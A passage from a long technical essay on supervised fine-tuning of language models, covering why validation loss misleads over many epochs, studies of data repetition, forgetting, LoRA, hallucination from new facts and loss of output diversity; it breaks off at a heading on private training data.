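Suppose the validation set is a single answer of ten tokens. Early in training, the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.4. The correct token is the most likely one at six positions, and another token is more likely at the other four. After more training, the model gives nine of the correct tokens 0.99 and the tenth only 0.0001.

| | Early in training | After more training |
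|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 0.4 at all ten positions | 0.99 at nine, 0.0001 at one |
| Mean loss | 0.916 | 0.930 |
| Positions where the correct token ranks first | 6 | 9 |

The loss has gone up even though the model now ranks the correct token first at nine positions instead of six, because one token accounts for 9.21 of the total loss of 9.30. The penalty for a single token has no upper limit, so one confident error can outweigh improvements at nine other positions.

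When a model gives low probability to a token in the reference answer, the harm depends on the token. Getting the last digit of a sum wrong makes the answer wrong, so the higher loss reflects a real error, but writing "But" where the reference has "However" does no harm. Validation loss compares the model with one reference answer, and most requests have many good ones. A model that strongly prefers "The capital is Canberra" may give almost no probability to the bare reference "Canberra", and its loss on that example will be very high even though its answer is correct.

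This also explains why Ouyang and colleagues had to treat their reward model differently, training it for just one epoch. The contractor preferred only one answer in each pair, so a reward model that confidently disagrees with that choice is wrong. When they shuffled all the ranked pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after even a single pass, and both its loss and its accuracy on new pairs got worse.

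Greater confidence may even help with long answers, because a model that concentrates its probability on a few tokens will write fewer strange ones. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of permanently derailing the text. A 5,000-token answer will then go wrong 99% of the time, but only 39% of the time if the chance falls to 0.01%. However, a more confident model will also repeat any mistakes it has learned more consistently.

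### Many passes over 1,600 examples

The strongest case for ignoring validation loss comes from Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained base models on long chains of thought from the Olmo 3 project's fine-tuning data, excluding examples of more than 10,000 tokens. They used a batch size of one, so the number of updates equaled the number of examples times the number of epochs. They could therefore fix training at 51,200 updates and vary only how often each example was repeated.

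Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, compared with 17% after one epoch on 51,200 examples. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for the one-epoch run, so if anything the comparison favoured the larger dataset.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens predicted correctly by Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
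| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 76.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 88.5% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 96.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 | 99.9% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 | 100% |

The training loss approached zero while the validation loss rose substantially. These models were badly overfit by the usual standard, but they did far better on the tests.

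Kopiczko and colleagues propose instead to stop training when the model's top prediction matches nearly every token of the training answers. This works for Olmo3-7B because its scores level off once it has memorised the data and stay level through 128 epochs. It works less well for the Qwen models. Qwen3-4B did best after eight epochs, when it predicted 96.1% of training tokens correctly, and its score had fallen six points by the time it reached 100%. Each row of the table also has fewer examples than the one above it, so the decline could come from too little variety instead of too much repetition.

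The results don't show that extra data is useless, either. In a separate experiment with maths solutions written by Qwen3-8B, the average was 26.1% after 16 epochs on 400 examples and 35.5% after 16 epochs on 1,600. The larger run also had four times as many updates, so the gain isn't due to the data alone. With solutions from a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in examples barely changed the average (20.6% and 20.8%).

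Two further checks support the result. The first used MMLU to test whether the repetition had damaged general knowledge. Training for many epochs on 200 examples lowered the score, but by less than one pass over a larger dataset with the same number of updates. The second compared training on Qwen3-8B solutions with wrong final answers to training on those with correct ones. After 16 epochs, a model trained only on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, while a model trained only on correct ones scored 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4%.

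Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions come from harder problems, which may be more useful for training. As with s1's half-correct solutions, the models may mainly have been learning how to work through a problem, including how to finish.

### The answers that never ended

This last point is also the main reason to doubt the headline comparison. The one-epoch Olmo model finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit, while the 32-epoch model finished about 89%. An unfinished answer scores zero because it contains no final result. Since no training example was longer than 10,000 tokens, most of the unfinished answers were probably repeating themselves.

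Kopiczko and colleagues publish the counts for GPQA, with four answers to each of 198 questions:

| Epochs | Examples | Finished, of 792 | Correct | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 244 | 105 | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 488 | 223 | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 781 | 317 | 41% |

Repetition may have taught the model more than when to stop, even though accuracy hardly changed among the answers that ended. The one-epoch model probably finished the easier questions, while the 16-epoch model finished nearly all of them. To match the 16-epoch model's 317 correct answers, the one-epoch model would have needed to get 212 of its 548 unfinished answers right, or 39%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Nobody knows which figure it would have come closer to, because the researchers didn't force the model to end those answers.

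It's also unclear why one epoch should fail to teach a model to stop. Every run in the first table trained on the end-of-turn token 51,200 times, so the one-epoch model had as much practice with it as the others. A likelier explanation is that repetition sharpened all the model's predictions, which kept it out of loops and let it reach a sensible place to end. The researchers did find that the models' predictions became more certain with more epochs, but they present the cause as an open problem.

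The gain still matters in practice, because an answer that never ends is useless. But a 22-point improvement in finished, correct answers is different from a 22-point improvement in reasoning, and a developer whose model already ends its answers reliably shouldn't expect a similar gain.

### Eight epochs on customers' tasks

O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten got a much less encouraging result from ordinary business data. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 5,000 examples from each of four customer datasets for one, two, four or eight epochs, using a separate run and learning-rate schedule for each length. Validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case and then rose, ending 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks. A 1.7-billion-parameter model overfit even faster.

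A model judge's scores on the trained task did not fall as the validation loss rose. O'Neill and colleagues say in one place that the scores held or rose through eight epochs and in another that they did not improve, so any gain was probably small. Someone who watched only these scores would have seen no harm in training longer.

The harm appeared on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. In about half the cases, scores fell as the epochs went on, steeply on the tasks that rely heavily on instructions. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before any fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the customer-support data, and 0.34 after eight. IFEval scores fell by similar amounts with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

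One extra run suggests that validation loss can miss this kind of damage. The team trained Qwen3-8B on the support data for eight epochs at a constant learning rate and compared it with a run whose rate decayed. The validation losses were almost the same, at 0.13 and 0.14, but the IFEval score was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with the decaying one. This single pair of runs suggests that some of the damage attributed to repeated examples comes from keeping the learning rate high for so long.

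The same study contains the best evidence in favour of validation loss. O'Neill and colleagues took 224 runs of the two 8-billion-parameter models, with various learning rates and batch sizes, and had GPT-5.5 judge the results on 200 test examples per task. With the model, dataset and tuning method held fixed, runs with lower loss tended to be judged better. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model, where −1 would mean that a run with lower loss was always judged better.

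These findings are compatible because a high validation loss can have different causes. The 224 runs each made a single pass over their data, so a high loss usually meant that the model had learned too little or that the learning rate had been too high, and either problem leads to worse answers. After several passes, a high loss can instead mean that the model has become very sure of one way of answering. Validation loss is therefore a good guide for choosing the learning rate but not the number of epochs.

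Validation loss is also a poor guide across model families, since Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but still scored lower with the judge. The judge wasn't independent of the training data, because the training answers had already passed the same evaluation. A model that had memorised the examples would therefore do well with this judge, which may partly explain why the task scores held up.

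### Damage that a test score can miss

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, looked for hidden problems in models whose accuracy had held up. They define over-memorisation as having high perplexity on test solutions but still getting the answers right. In one run, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems for 20 epochs at a low learning rate. Its perplexity on GSM8K solutions rose to 16, but its accuracy stayed above 70%. Over-memorisation began sooner at higher learning rates, and sooner with full fine-tuning than with LoRA.

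The pattern also appeared in programming, where perplexity rose from 1.66 to 4.08 over ten epochs while accuracy rose from 38% to 51%. Ruan and colleagues also report it for GPQA, but accuracy there ended at 25%, which is what guessing would give, so this result doesn't show that a model keeps its skill as perplexity rises.

In one comparison, two versions of the same model, saved after three and ten epochs, both solved about 76% of GSM8K problems, although the later version's perplexity was four and a half times as high.

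| Test | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1 | 72.4 |
| Six other maths and science tests | 60.2 | 58.1 |

The added sentences, such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together," lowered the earlier version's score by 1.5 points and the later version's by 4.0. On the other tests, the later version scored 2.1 points lower than the earlier one. Nearly half of that gap comes from one multiple-choice test on which both versions scored below chance, so the format may have been the problem. Without that test, the gap is about 1.2 points. Ruan and colleagues also found that the over-memorised model wrote less varied answers and that its confidence was a poorer guide to its accuracy. These drawbacks seem real but small, and the evidence for them comes from a single pair of checkpoints.

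A more worrying possibility is that the damage appears only when someone trains the model again. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested this on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved about 95% of a set of competition problems. Sheikh trained copies of it on the model's own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught no new mathematics. Each copy had 140 updates on batches of 32:

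- One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- Another saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- A third saw the same 579 problems about eight times each, but with a different correct solution nearly every time.

All three still solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained them for one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning on 8,544 examples written by people, as a company might do when adapting a released model. The copy that had repeated its solutions fell to 86.0%, while the others stayed at 94.8% and 95.0%. In a harsher test, with 20 updates at three times the learning rate, that copy fell to 59.3% and the others' scores didn't change.

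The third copy was trained on as few problems as the first but was not harmed, so the harm came from repeating the same text many times. The amount of repetition also mattered, since a version saved after about three passes lost little on either of the harsher tests.

A held-out loss would have given some warning in this case. Before the second round of training, the copy with repeated solutions gave the original model's solutions about 10% less probability per token, raising the loss by roughly 0.1, while its accuracy was unchanged. But Sheikh made another copy nearly as overconfident without any repetition, and it survived both of the harsher tests, so the higher loss was a symptom and probably not the whole cause.

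Some caution is warranted because this is a preprint by one researcher, and the size of the drop varied widely between runs, from 13 to 61 points in one of the harsher tests. The damaged model also recovered its reasoning almost completely after five updates on a total of 160 new worked solutions. However, Sheikh registered predictions in advance, including the one about the third copy, and reports the 17 out of 70 that failed.

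### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | Starting model | Training answers | Most epochs | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopiczko and colleagues | Pretrained only | Reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens | 256 | Correct final answers |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Already good at following instructions | Customers' tasks | 8 | Model judge, IFEval |
| Ruan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and two others | Mostly worked maths solutions | 20 | Correct final answers |
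| Sheikh | Pretrained only, already strong at the task | The model's own solutions | About 8 | Correct answers before and after more training |

In all of the studies, the loss on held-out text rose, or the model gave that text less probability, while answers to the kind of task it was trained on stayed as good or improved. The studies differ on whether further epochs bring any benefit and on what else those epochs damage.

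The starting model probably explains much of the difference in how much repetition helped. Kopiczko and colleagues began with models that had never learned to finish a long piece of reasoning, so those models had much to gain from learning to use one format reliably. O'Neill and colleagues' models could already act as assistants. They learned their new task within an epoch or two, and further training mainly risked weakening their general ability to follow instructions. Sheikh's model gained nothing from repetition because it could already solve nearly everything in the test.

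Extra certainty helps more when answers are long, because a long answer offers thousands of chances to go wrong. It does little for a model that sorts support tickets or fills in a form, which writes far less. The type of task also matters. Most maths problems have several valid solutions, so a model can diverge from the reference and still be right. If a task has exactly one acceptable output, any divergence is an error, so a rising loss is a more serious concern.

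The most direct contradiction arises because two teams used different measures. O'Neill and colleagues advise developers to add fresh examples instead of repeating old ones, because fresh examples lowered the loss in all 30 of their matched comparisons. Kopiczko and colleagues advise the opposite because repetition raised accuracy, but it also raised the loss in their experiments, so the two teams might well have agreed if they had used the same measure. O'Neill and colleagues' own results show that the loss is a misleading measure when the number of epochs varies, which weakens their case for fresh data. Their stronger evidence is that IFEval scores were lower after four epochs than after one in ten of twelve cases, by 0.15 on average, even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples.

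An experiment to settle the matter would start from two versions of one model, before and after instruction tuning, and train each on short answers and on long reasoning. With the number of updates fixed, it would compare the same three treatments that Sheikh used: a few answers repeated, many answers seen once, and a few prompts with a new answer each time. Every version would then face the same tests:

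- Accuracy, with the software forcing any unfinished answer to a close.
- Ratings by people who don't know which version wrote what.
- IFEval or something similar, to check behaviour outside the trained task.
- All of the above again after a round of unrelated training.

If the advantage that Kopiczko and colleagues found for repetition remained once every answer had to end, repetition would be improving the reasoning itself rather than mostly teaching the model to finish its answers.

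Researchers can check how much of the rise in loss comes from overconfidence by dividing all the logits by a constant chosen on separate data. This makes the model less certain without changing which token ranks first. In the ten-token example, if only two tokens compete at each position, dividing by 3.5 lowers the mean loss from 0.93 to 0.48, compared with 0.916 early in training. A recovery like this means the model has become overconfident. If the loss stays high, the model has started to rank worse tokens first, which is more likely to show in its answers.

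### What developers can do about it

The best-supported remedy is to decide when to stop training by evaluating generated answers. Ouyang and colleagues did this with a reward model, and Zhou and colleagues did it by reading answers to 50 prompts. But with only 50 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about seven percentage points, so one of two equally good saved versions will often win 57% of the comparisons by luck. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about two points. The test set should also include requests unrelated to the training data, because O'Neill and colleagues found the damage on such requests.

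Kopiczko and colleagues' rule of stopping when the model has memorised its training answers takes less compute, because it needs no generated text. But it would have lowered Qwen3-4B's score by six points, so it is better treated as an upper limit on training length.

**Dropout** sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any one of them. Both early teams applied it to the connections that carry information from layer to layer. Ouyang and colleagues used a rate of 0.2, but their InstructGPT models still overfit after one epoch. Zhou and colleagues raised the rate from zero at the bottom layer to 0.3 at the top. Neither team published a comparison with an otherwise identical run without dropout, so their use of it is little evidence that it helps.

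Training with **loss on the instructions** removes the usual mask on the prompt, so the model learns to predict the prompt as well as the response. Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this on 21 benchmarks in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*. It often helped, and in the best case it more than doubled a model's score on AlpacaEval. It worked best with few training examples, or with long instructions and short answers, as expected if the instructions act as extra text that is harder to overfit. Short prompts with long answers, as in LIMA's wikiHow examples, provide little extra text to learn from.

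**Noise on the embeddings** slightly alters the input each time the model sees an example. In *NEFTune* (2023), Jain and colleagues added a random number to every entry of the vectors that represent the input tokens. Each number lies between −1 and 1 before they scale it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}$$

where L is the number of tokens, d the length of each vector, and α a constant such as 5. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, this raised its AlpacaEval score from 29.8% to 64.7%. On better datasets the gains were nearer 10 points. The noise also made the models write longer answers, and AlpacaEval's judge tends to prefer those, so the figures probably overstate the improvement. Both this result and the best one for instruction loss come from the same judged benchmark, and neither is evidence that a model reasons better.

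More recently, Ruan and colleagues proposed two methods that they report reduce over-memorisation. One merges checkpoints by combining model weights saved at different points in training. The other uses a loss that weights the training data according to how far the model has memorised it.

A developer with few prompts can avoid the repetition by sampling several correct answers to each one and using a different answer in every epoch. This prevented the damage in every setting where Sheikh tried it. It is easy when a program can check the answers, but much harder for data like LIMA's, where people wrote or selected each response by hand. If a model has already been trained on repeated answers, a developer who fine-tunes it further can mix some of the original solutions into the new data, if they are available. The model kept its accuracy when these solutions made up 6.25% of each batch, although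 Sheikh tested this only at the lower learning rate.

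## What fine-tuning on a small set can damage

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that its score on the trained task doesn't show. For example, O'Neill and colleagues found that IFEval scores dropped after repeated epochs, although scores on the customers' own tasks held up. Besides losing earlier abilities, a fine-tuned model may invent more facts, give less varied answers, or reproduce private details from its training examples.

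### Forgetting and the learning rate

Every training step changes weights that the model also uses for other texts, so some forgetting is hard to avoid. How much the model forgets depends heavily on the learning rate. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 examples, each pairing a patient's note and a clinical question with worked reasoning. They kept the checkpoint that did best on MedCalc and tested it on general benchmarks of maths, programming and instruction following. The table gives scores in per cent.

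| Model | MedCalc, rate 10⁻⁶ | MedCalc, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 10⁻⁶ | General, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the higher rate gained 2.4 points on MedCalc and cost 31 points on everything else. For Gemma it was worse on both.

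The lower rate is a thirtieth of the 3 × 10⁻⁵ that the Baseten team found best for full fine-tuning. The two results are compatible because the Baseten team chose its rate by validation loss on the trained task, which doesn't measure other abilities. A developer who tunes the learning rate that way may well pick one that badly damages those abilities.

Forgetting can also worsen answers to the kind of question the model was trained on. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average. On requests that combined a maths problem with formatting rules, the fine-tuned model got the maths right more often (65.0%, up from 40.6%) but failed to follow the rules.

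### Why a few hard tokens do much of the harm

Lin, Wang and colleagues found that their models already gave most tokens in the MedCalc answers a probability close to 1. The tokens with lower probabilities often carried specialist knowledge, such as the number in a conversion factor for painkillers. The gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so these few tokens account for much of each update.

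The researchers analysed this mathematically by treating forgetting as a rise in the loss on text the model already predicts well. Under simplifying assumptions, a model that improves by Δ on the new data forgets at most

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ are constants. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so even very slow training comes with no guarantee against forgetting. They also show that the largest safe step falls with the square root of the number of hard tokens per example. Four times as many hard tokens would halve it.

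This fits the results on the other dataset, ESCI, where the task is to judge how well a product matches a shopper's search. The higher learning rate did about as well as the lower one when the training answers contained only a label, but worse when they also contained written reasoning.

Small reasoning datasets may be especially risky in this respect because their answers are very long. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on LIMO's mathematics examples, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored lower in all 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The reported drop was 11.97% in engineering and 5.7% in physics but only 0.89% in mathematics, so testing the model on mathematics alone would have missed nearly all of the damage.

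To reduce the effect of hard tokens, Lin, Wang and colleagues propose token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), which multiplies each token's loss ℓ by a weight:

$$w_t = e^{-\ell_t/\tau} = p_t^{1/\tau}$$

Here τ is the median loss in the current batch. A token with that loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with twice that loss gets 0.14. Weights have a minimum so that the model still learns something from the hardest tokens, whose weights rise as the model gets better at predicting them. With τ fixed at 1 and no minimum, TALR would be the same as dynamic fine-tuning.

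At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1 to 50.2 and lowered the MedCalc score by 1.7 points. But ordinary training at the lower rate gave a general score of 69.2 and a MedCalc score 0.8 points below that of TALR at the higher rate. Lowering the learning rate is therefore the better remedy to try first, and it's simpler. Adding TALR at the lower rate raised the general score by 2.5 points but lowered the MedCalc score by 3.3. The researchers lost access to their computing resources before they could try larger models or more datasets, so it's unclear how widely these results apply.

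### Does LoRA prevent forgetting?

LoRA changes the weights in a more restricted way than full fine-tuning, which might protect earlier abilities. Biderman, Portes and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), searching for the best learning rate for each method. They trained for 1 to 16 epochs on a set of about 110,000 programming examples or one of about 395,000 maths examples, both far larger than LIMA's set. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, where guessing would average about 0.33.

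After training on code, the model scored 0.414 on these tests with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. LoRA forgot less partly because it learned less, since rank 64 also did worse at programming. But rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on programming problems and still forgot less. After 16 epochs of maths, the two methods scored almost the same (0.567 for LoRA and 0.559 for full fine-tuning), and full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, did little to prevent forgetting.

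*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but could cause more at high learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), penalizing changes to the weights recovered about four points of earlier ability, though a stronger penalty also slowed learning.

The MedCalc experiments, where LoRA did much worse and averaged only 18% on the trained task at the lower learning rate, weren't a fair test of it. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA usually needs rates between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, at least ten times as high as either rate tried on MedCalc. O'Neill and colleagues tuned LoRA's rate and saw similar drops in IFEval scores with both methods. LoRA probably reduces forgetting in many cases, but developers still need to test for it.

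### Base models that become more fragile

The amount of forgetting also depends on the base model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining. But after instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard reasoning and knowledge tests. It scored lower even though they tuned the learning rate separately for each version.

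The saved versions came from a single pretraining run and so differed in their final pretraining learning rates, which could have affected the result. To rule this out, the team pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. The higher that rate, the sooner the damage outweighed the benefit of extra pretraining.

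For today's larger models, this decline is a possible risk, not an established result. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the decline in OLMo-1B began at roughly 2,500. Llama-3-8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, so it may be much closer to the point where the decline begins.

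### Invented facts

Suppose a demonstration asks where a little-known village is and answers with the right county. If the base model has no information about the village, it can only learn to output this particular county. It may also learn to answer such questions with a confident name whether or not it has a basis for one, and the loss is the same in either case.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They first had to find out which facts the model already had. For each question, they used ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected one most-probable answer and 16 random samples per prompt. These 170 answers put the question into one of four categories:

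| Category | Share of questions | The base model's answers | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 24% | Most-probable answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | 23% | Most-probable answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | 17% | Only random samples ever correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | 36% | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? |

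The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size, each about six times as large as LIMA's, made up of different categories. For each dataset, they trained one version until accuracy on development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, and another for 50 epochs, by which point it could answer every training question. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

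| Training questions | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known test questions, early stop | Highly known test questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known only | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

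The bottom right figure covers questions for which the model's top answer was always correct before fine-tuning. After 50 epochs on unknown facts, the model got 44% of them wrong.

The unknown examples did little harm at first because the model learned them slowly. At the early stopping point, it could answer most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones from the dataset made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model fitted them. Gekhman and colleagues summarise this with a linear formula:

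$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{known}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unknown}}{N}$$

N is the size of the dataset, and the other two counts are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has fitted so far. If half the dataset is unknown, fitting all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the drop from 43.0 to 38.8 in the table. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. A similar formula held for types of question missing from training, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

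These results show that fitting unknown facts makes answers less accurate, but they don't show why. The model may have learned to guess, or it may have forgotten more because fitting entirely new facts took larger weight changes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two relevant findings by other teams. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response imitates the training responses to questions it didn't know. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned names become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The first finding supports learned guessing, while the second looks more like interference between new and old facts, and both may well happen.

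### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

If a model copies its training responses to unknown questions, a developer can change those responses. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown half of one dataset with "I don't know".

| | Answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, early stop | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
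| "I don't know", early stop | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| Original answers, 50 epochs | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know", 50 epochs | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show that the remedy cut wrong answers by more than half but also made the model decline some questions it would otherwise have got right. That is worthwhile for uses such as medical advice, where a wrong answer can do serious harm, but not where wrong answers matter little.

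The labels have to match the model being trained. A fact that one base model lacks may be familiar to another, and training the second to say "I don't know" would teach it to withhold something it could have answered. Sorting the facts also takes a lot of computation, more than 15 million model runs in this experiment. It would be harder for long answers, which usually mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. The experiment used only one model and short factual questions, so it's uncertain how large the effect would be in ordinary instruction tuning. Even so, according to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took such findings into account in Llama 3 by matching the instruction-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining.

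An easier precaution is to stop training early, or to leave out facts that the base model never gets right. The best results in these experiments came from training on facts that the base model sometimes got right, rather than facts it always got right. Because all the training sets had the same format, this is some evidence against the strictest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### Loss of variety

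Most instruction-tuning datasets give one answer per prompt, even when many would be acceptable. The loss keeps falling until that answer has all the probability. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four possible tokens, at probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the demonstration uses the third. Ordinary training lowers the probability of the other three at every step and has no natural stopping point.

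In its simplest form, their alternative, GEM, takes probability only from the token that is currently most likely, and stops once the demonstrated token becomes the most likely. With small steps, the probabilities in the example end at roughly 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. A program that always picks the most likely token would now produce the demonstrated one, but the two main alternatives can still be sampled.

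Researchers measure variety in several ways:

- **Entropy**, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It can also rise because the model gives more probability to nonsense.
- **Distinct answers** are counted among repeated samples for one prompt. This is easy to measure, but two programs that differ only in a variable name count as different.
- **Pass@n** is the share of problems for which at least one of n samples is correct. It needs an automatic check for correctness.

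Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in pass@n. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem half the time. Both are right in 50% of their attempts, but with 32 samples per problem, the first model solves only one problem and the second almost certainly solves both.

When Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 programs for each problem, the fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct programs than the base model, and the LoRA models fell in between. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) confirmed the narrowing in several model families, including three that had only been pretrained. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained with a form of LoRA, so LoRA alone doesn't prevent the narrowing.

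Li and colleagues tested GEM on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5 points higher on chat and 8 points higher on programming after GEM than after ordinary fine-tuning, and it often matched the ordinary model with half as many samples. GEM also reduced the alignment tax, the loss of earlier abilities, by 83%. Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that the full GEM loss is equivalent to the ordinary loss computed on sharpened probabilities. If training ran to its theoretical end, GEM would give the same result as ordinary training followed by sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities. Real training stops well before that, so the two methods can still give different models.

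Klypa and Cherednichenko blame the loss of variety on forgetting and on the neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. Their loss function, TOFU, combines GEM with a weight that favours tokens the model doesn't yet predict well. This weighting is almost the reverse of TALR's. The weights below assume a median loss of 0.69 for TALR and a typical focusing parameter of 2 for TOFU.

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Weight in TALR | Weight in TOFU |
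|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.001, or the minimum weight | 1.07 |

The two methods have different aims, but both reportedly reduce forgetting. A surprising token may be part of a rare and valuable pattern or just an awkward phrase, and the loss doesn't distinguish the two. TALR is probably safer when the demonstrations are noisy, and TOFU is probably safer when someone has checked them carefully, but this needs to be tested in a direct comparison.

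### Does less variety hurt later reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) raises the probability of good answers that the model has sampled. If every sample for a problem contains the same mistake, none earns a reward and RL has nothing to reinforce. A model whose answers vary little should therefore be a poor starting point for RL. Chu and colleagues could not repair an overfitted checkpoint with RL, which fits this explanation, although overfitting may have done other damage too.

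When supervised fine-tuning makes a model too certain, developers can't easily fix it later. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that this certainty is why rewarding entropy during RL often brings little benefit. But adding the same reward during supervised fine-tuning raised entropy without improving pass@32, so the extra variety was mostly useless. The paper's own method raises entropy only at tokens where the model is already uncertain. *SED-SFT* (2026) similarly argues that many tokens have only one sensible continuation, such as the next digit in a calculation, and that encouraging alternatives there may lower accuracy.

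A cleaner test would run the same RL on several supervised checkpoints with equal accuracy but different pass@n. Less variety isn't always bad. Kopiczko and colleagues' models finished more of their long answers as their predictions became more certain. Someone who wants a single reliable answer may also prefer a model that gives the same one every time.

### Private details in the training set

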